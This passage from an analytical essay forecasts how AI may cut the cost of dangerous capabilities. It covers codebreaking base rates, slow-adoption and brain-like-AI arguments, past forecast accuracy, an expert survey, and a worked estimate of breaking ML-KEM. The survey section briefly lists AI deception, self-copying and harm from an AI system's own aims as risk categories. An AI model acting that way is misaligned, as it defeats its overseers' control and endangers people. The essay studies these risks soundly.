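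If discoverers disclose only half of what they find, the true rate of discovery is twice the published rate, which raises the forecast. But secrecy also delays small actors' access to those discoveries, which lowers it. AI companies already withhold some of their results on cryptography, so published counts will probably become a less accurate measure of what the leading laboratories can do.

The last adjustment is for the number of capabilities at risk. If each of forty capabilities has an independent 1% chance per year of a collapse in cost, the chance of at least one collapse within a decade is 98%. But one idea can make several capabilities cheap at once, as the attacks on related ciphers did. If the forty depended on ten independent ideas, four capabilities to each, the chance would be 63%. The expected number of collapses is just under four in both cases, but with shared ideas they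 come in groups of four, which makes both a decade with none and a decade with many more likely.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that a new AI method affects the world only after people build products with it and organisations change how they work. Electricity is their best example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, economists could find little effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

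They see the same delay in AI. They list about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most still use decades-old statistical methods. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct challenge to a forecast like this one is that AI risk has "no useful reference class". Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar cases nor known rules to work from, so the forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

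The table partly supports them, since the choice of reference class changes the answer 66-fold. But the objection applies most strongly to a single overall probability of catastrophe. Whether someone will break a particular cipher is a much narrower question, and 69 designs submitted in the same year are a useful reference class for it. Forecasters need judgement mainly to decide how far AI has changed the rate.

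Slow adoption also protects people less from attacks than from job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that their argument about slow diffusion concerns the labour market, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They also accept that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat restrictions on access to AI.

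Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should spend more on defences that work whoever the attacker is, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software in hospitals and schools. For years, free tools have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made these tools a standard part of security. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same could happen with AI, though they expect a difficult transition for badly protected systems.

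One of their predictions has held so far. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on a broader set of questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025.

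### A new kind of AI that anyone could train

Steven Byrnes thinks a far larger fall in cost is coming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that today's language models are an inefficient route to AI as capable as people, and that a much better learning algorithm exists because the human brain uses one. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. People with this brain design invented farming, science and computers, though it didn't evolve for any of them.

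Byrnes guesses that a computer program using such an algorithm could learn everything it needs on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superhuman AI might take 0 to 30 person-years. Tens of thousands of groups could then train it, and a government that watched only large data centres would miss most of them. He expects, without much confidence, human-level AI of this kind in "probably 5–25 years".

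He concedes that history is evidence against his view, because valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made much earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. He thinks a simple solution can still take a long time to find. He expects language models to help with the search only in the way earlier research tools have.

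Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how soon this could happen. One saw no reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm. Another pointed out that several rivals to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a limit. But that limit might come from the whole current approach, in which case it would be weak evidence about a different one.

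The best argument for a shorter wait was that experiments are getting cheaper. One commenter estimated that a person's brain does the equivalent of very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030, so many more groups will be able to test ideas at the scale of a human brain. The same commenter thought such reasons alone could not justify more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years, which is equivalent to just under 3% a year.

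If Byrnes is right, a small group could be the first to reach a dangerous capability. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect the biggest spenders to be first, with a short "critical period" before smaller groups follow. They want the leading companies to use that period to tell governments what they have found. But they note that some specialised models, including ones for biology, may be dangerous without needing much computation.

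Recent experience fits Heim and Pilz's view better, since leading companies' models have reached new hacking abilities first and open models have followed within months. But Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace all of these models, so their record can't rule out his scenario. His scenario deserves some weight, but it shouldn't be the default forecast because it depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

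### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, but still made two of the worst misses below.

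| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
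| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematical result arrived about 28 years earlier than researchers had expected, which is evidence against Byrnes's view that language models will be just another research tool.

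The median expert's programming forecast was worse than Todd's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that expert predicted scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread test scores. These scores usually follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

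Some forecasts were too high or about right. Todd expected $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different set of predictions, which covered only 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and most of the others were fairly close. The one bad miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

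People have made the opposite error about events outside the computer, expecting too much or expecting it too soon. Forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, but 5% did. Official estimates repeatedly gave too early a date for an Iranian bomb. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth, as Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect. So a forecaster should probably raise estimates of what AI will be able to discover, but not raise estimates of the resulting harm by the same factor.

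### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about the harm directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new, and a 12% chance if they took "pragmatic" precautions. Spread evenly over five years, these are rates of about 4.7% and 2.5% a year.

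The definitions were broad. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if the losses were large enough. "Dangerous capabilities" included deception and self-copying by AI systems as well as help with weapons. The harm could come from misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but some tournaments used much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths.

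The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not about the danger. Saeri and colleagues say the estimates are beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but the researchers did not ask about this, and the outcomes are probably correlated.

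The result is a useful record of how worried informed people are and how much they think ordinary precautions would help. It can't replace a base rate for discoveries, because a discovery leads to a catastrophe only if someone uses the capability and the defences fail.

### A worked forecast for one cipher

Codebreaking has the most complete record, so it is the easiest capability to forecast. The forecast here concerns ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard that already protects much web traffic. It is the chance that, by December 2036, somebody can use a published method to read a message protected by ML-KEM's smallest version in under a week on one ordinary computer.

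Two records suggest a starting rate. The 48 designs that survived round 1 had six breaks this cheap in about 216 cipher-years, or one per 36 cipher-years. This rate is probably too high for ML-KEM, because NIST chose it after several more years of review. RSA, AES and elliptic curve cryptography add about 115 cipher-years without a published break this cheap at commonly used key sizes. Adding those years to the 36 gives one break per 151 cipher-years, which is probably too low because these three ciphers are well known partly because they survived.

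ML-KEM may not closely resemble any of these ciphers, so the calculation gives each record the weight of only one past break. If AI makes research *m* times as fast, ten years count as 10*m* years, and the chance of a break in that time is 10*m* ÷ (*b* + 10*m*), where *b* is 36 or 151.

| Record used | No change in pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New designs only | 22% | 45% | 74% |
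| New designs and three old ciphers | 6% | 17% | 40% |

The estimates range from 6% to 45% for speed-ups of up to threefold. They depend most on how much AI speeds up the search for attacks. A tenfold speed-up multiplies the chance by three to six, while switching from one record to the other changes it by a factor of about two to three and a half. The estimates in the tenfold column are probably too high, because faster research doesn't help if no cheap attack exists.

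New evidence could also change the numbers soon. If the reported weakness in elliptic curve cryptography turns out to allow an attack this cheap, the second record would contain two breaks instead of one, and its 6% would become 12%, before any allowance for faster research.

The delay between the discovery and its first use by a small group depends mostly on who makes the discovery. If academics publish working code, criminals could be using it within weeks, as they did with the leaked Windows exploit. An AI company would probably keep the method secret at first, but OpenAI apparently needed only a month or two to match Anthropic's finding, and open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Turning a method into a usable tool would also take some time, so a reasonable range for the delay is one month to one year. An intelligence agency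 might keep the secret for much longer, as the NSA did for about 16 years with differential cryptanalysis. A one-year delay would still be much shorter than the four to nine years that the executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies to replace their ciphers.
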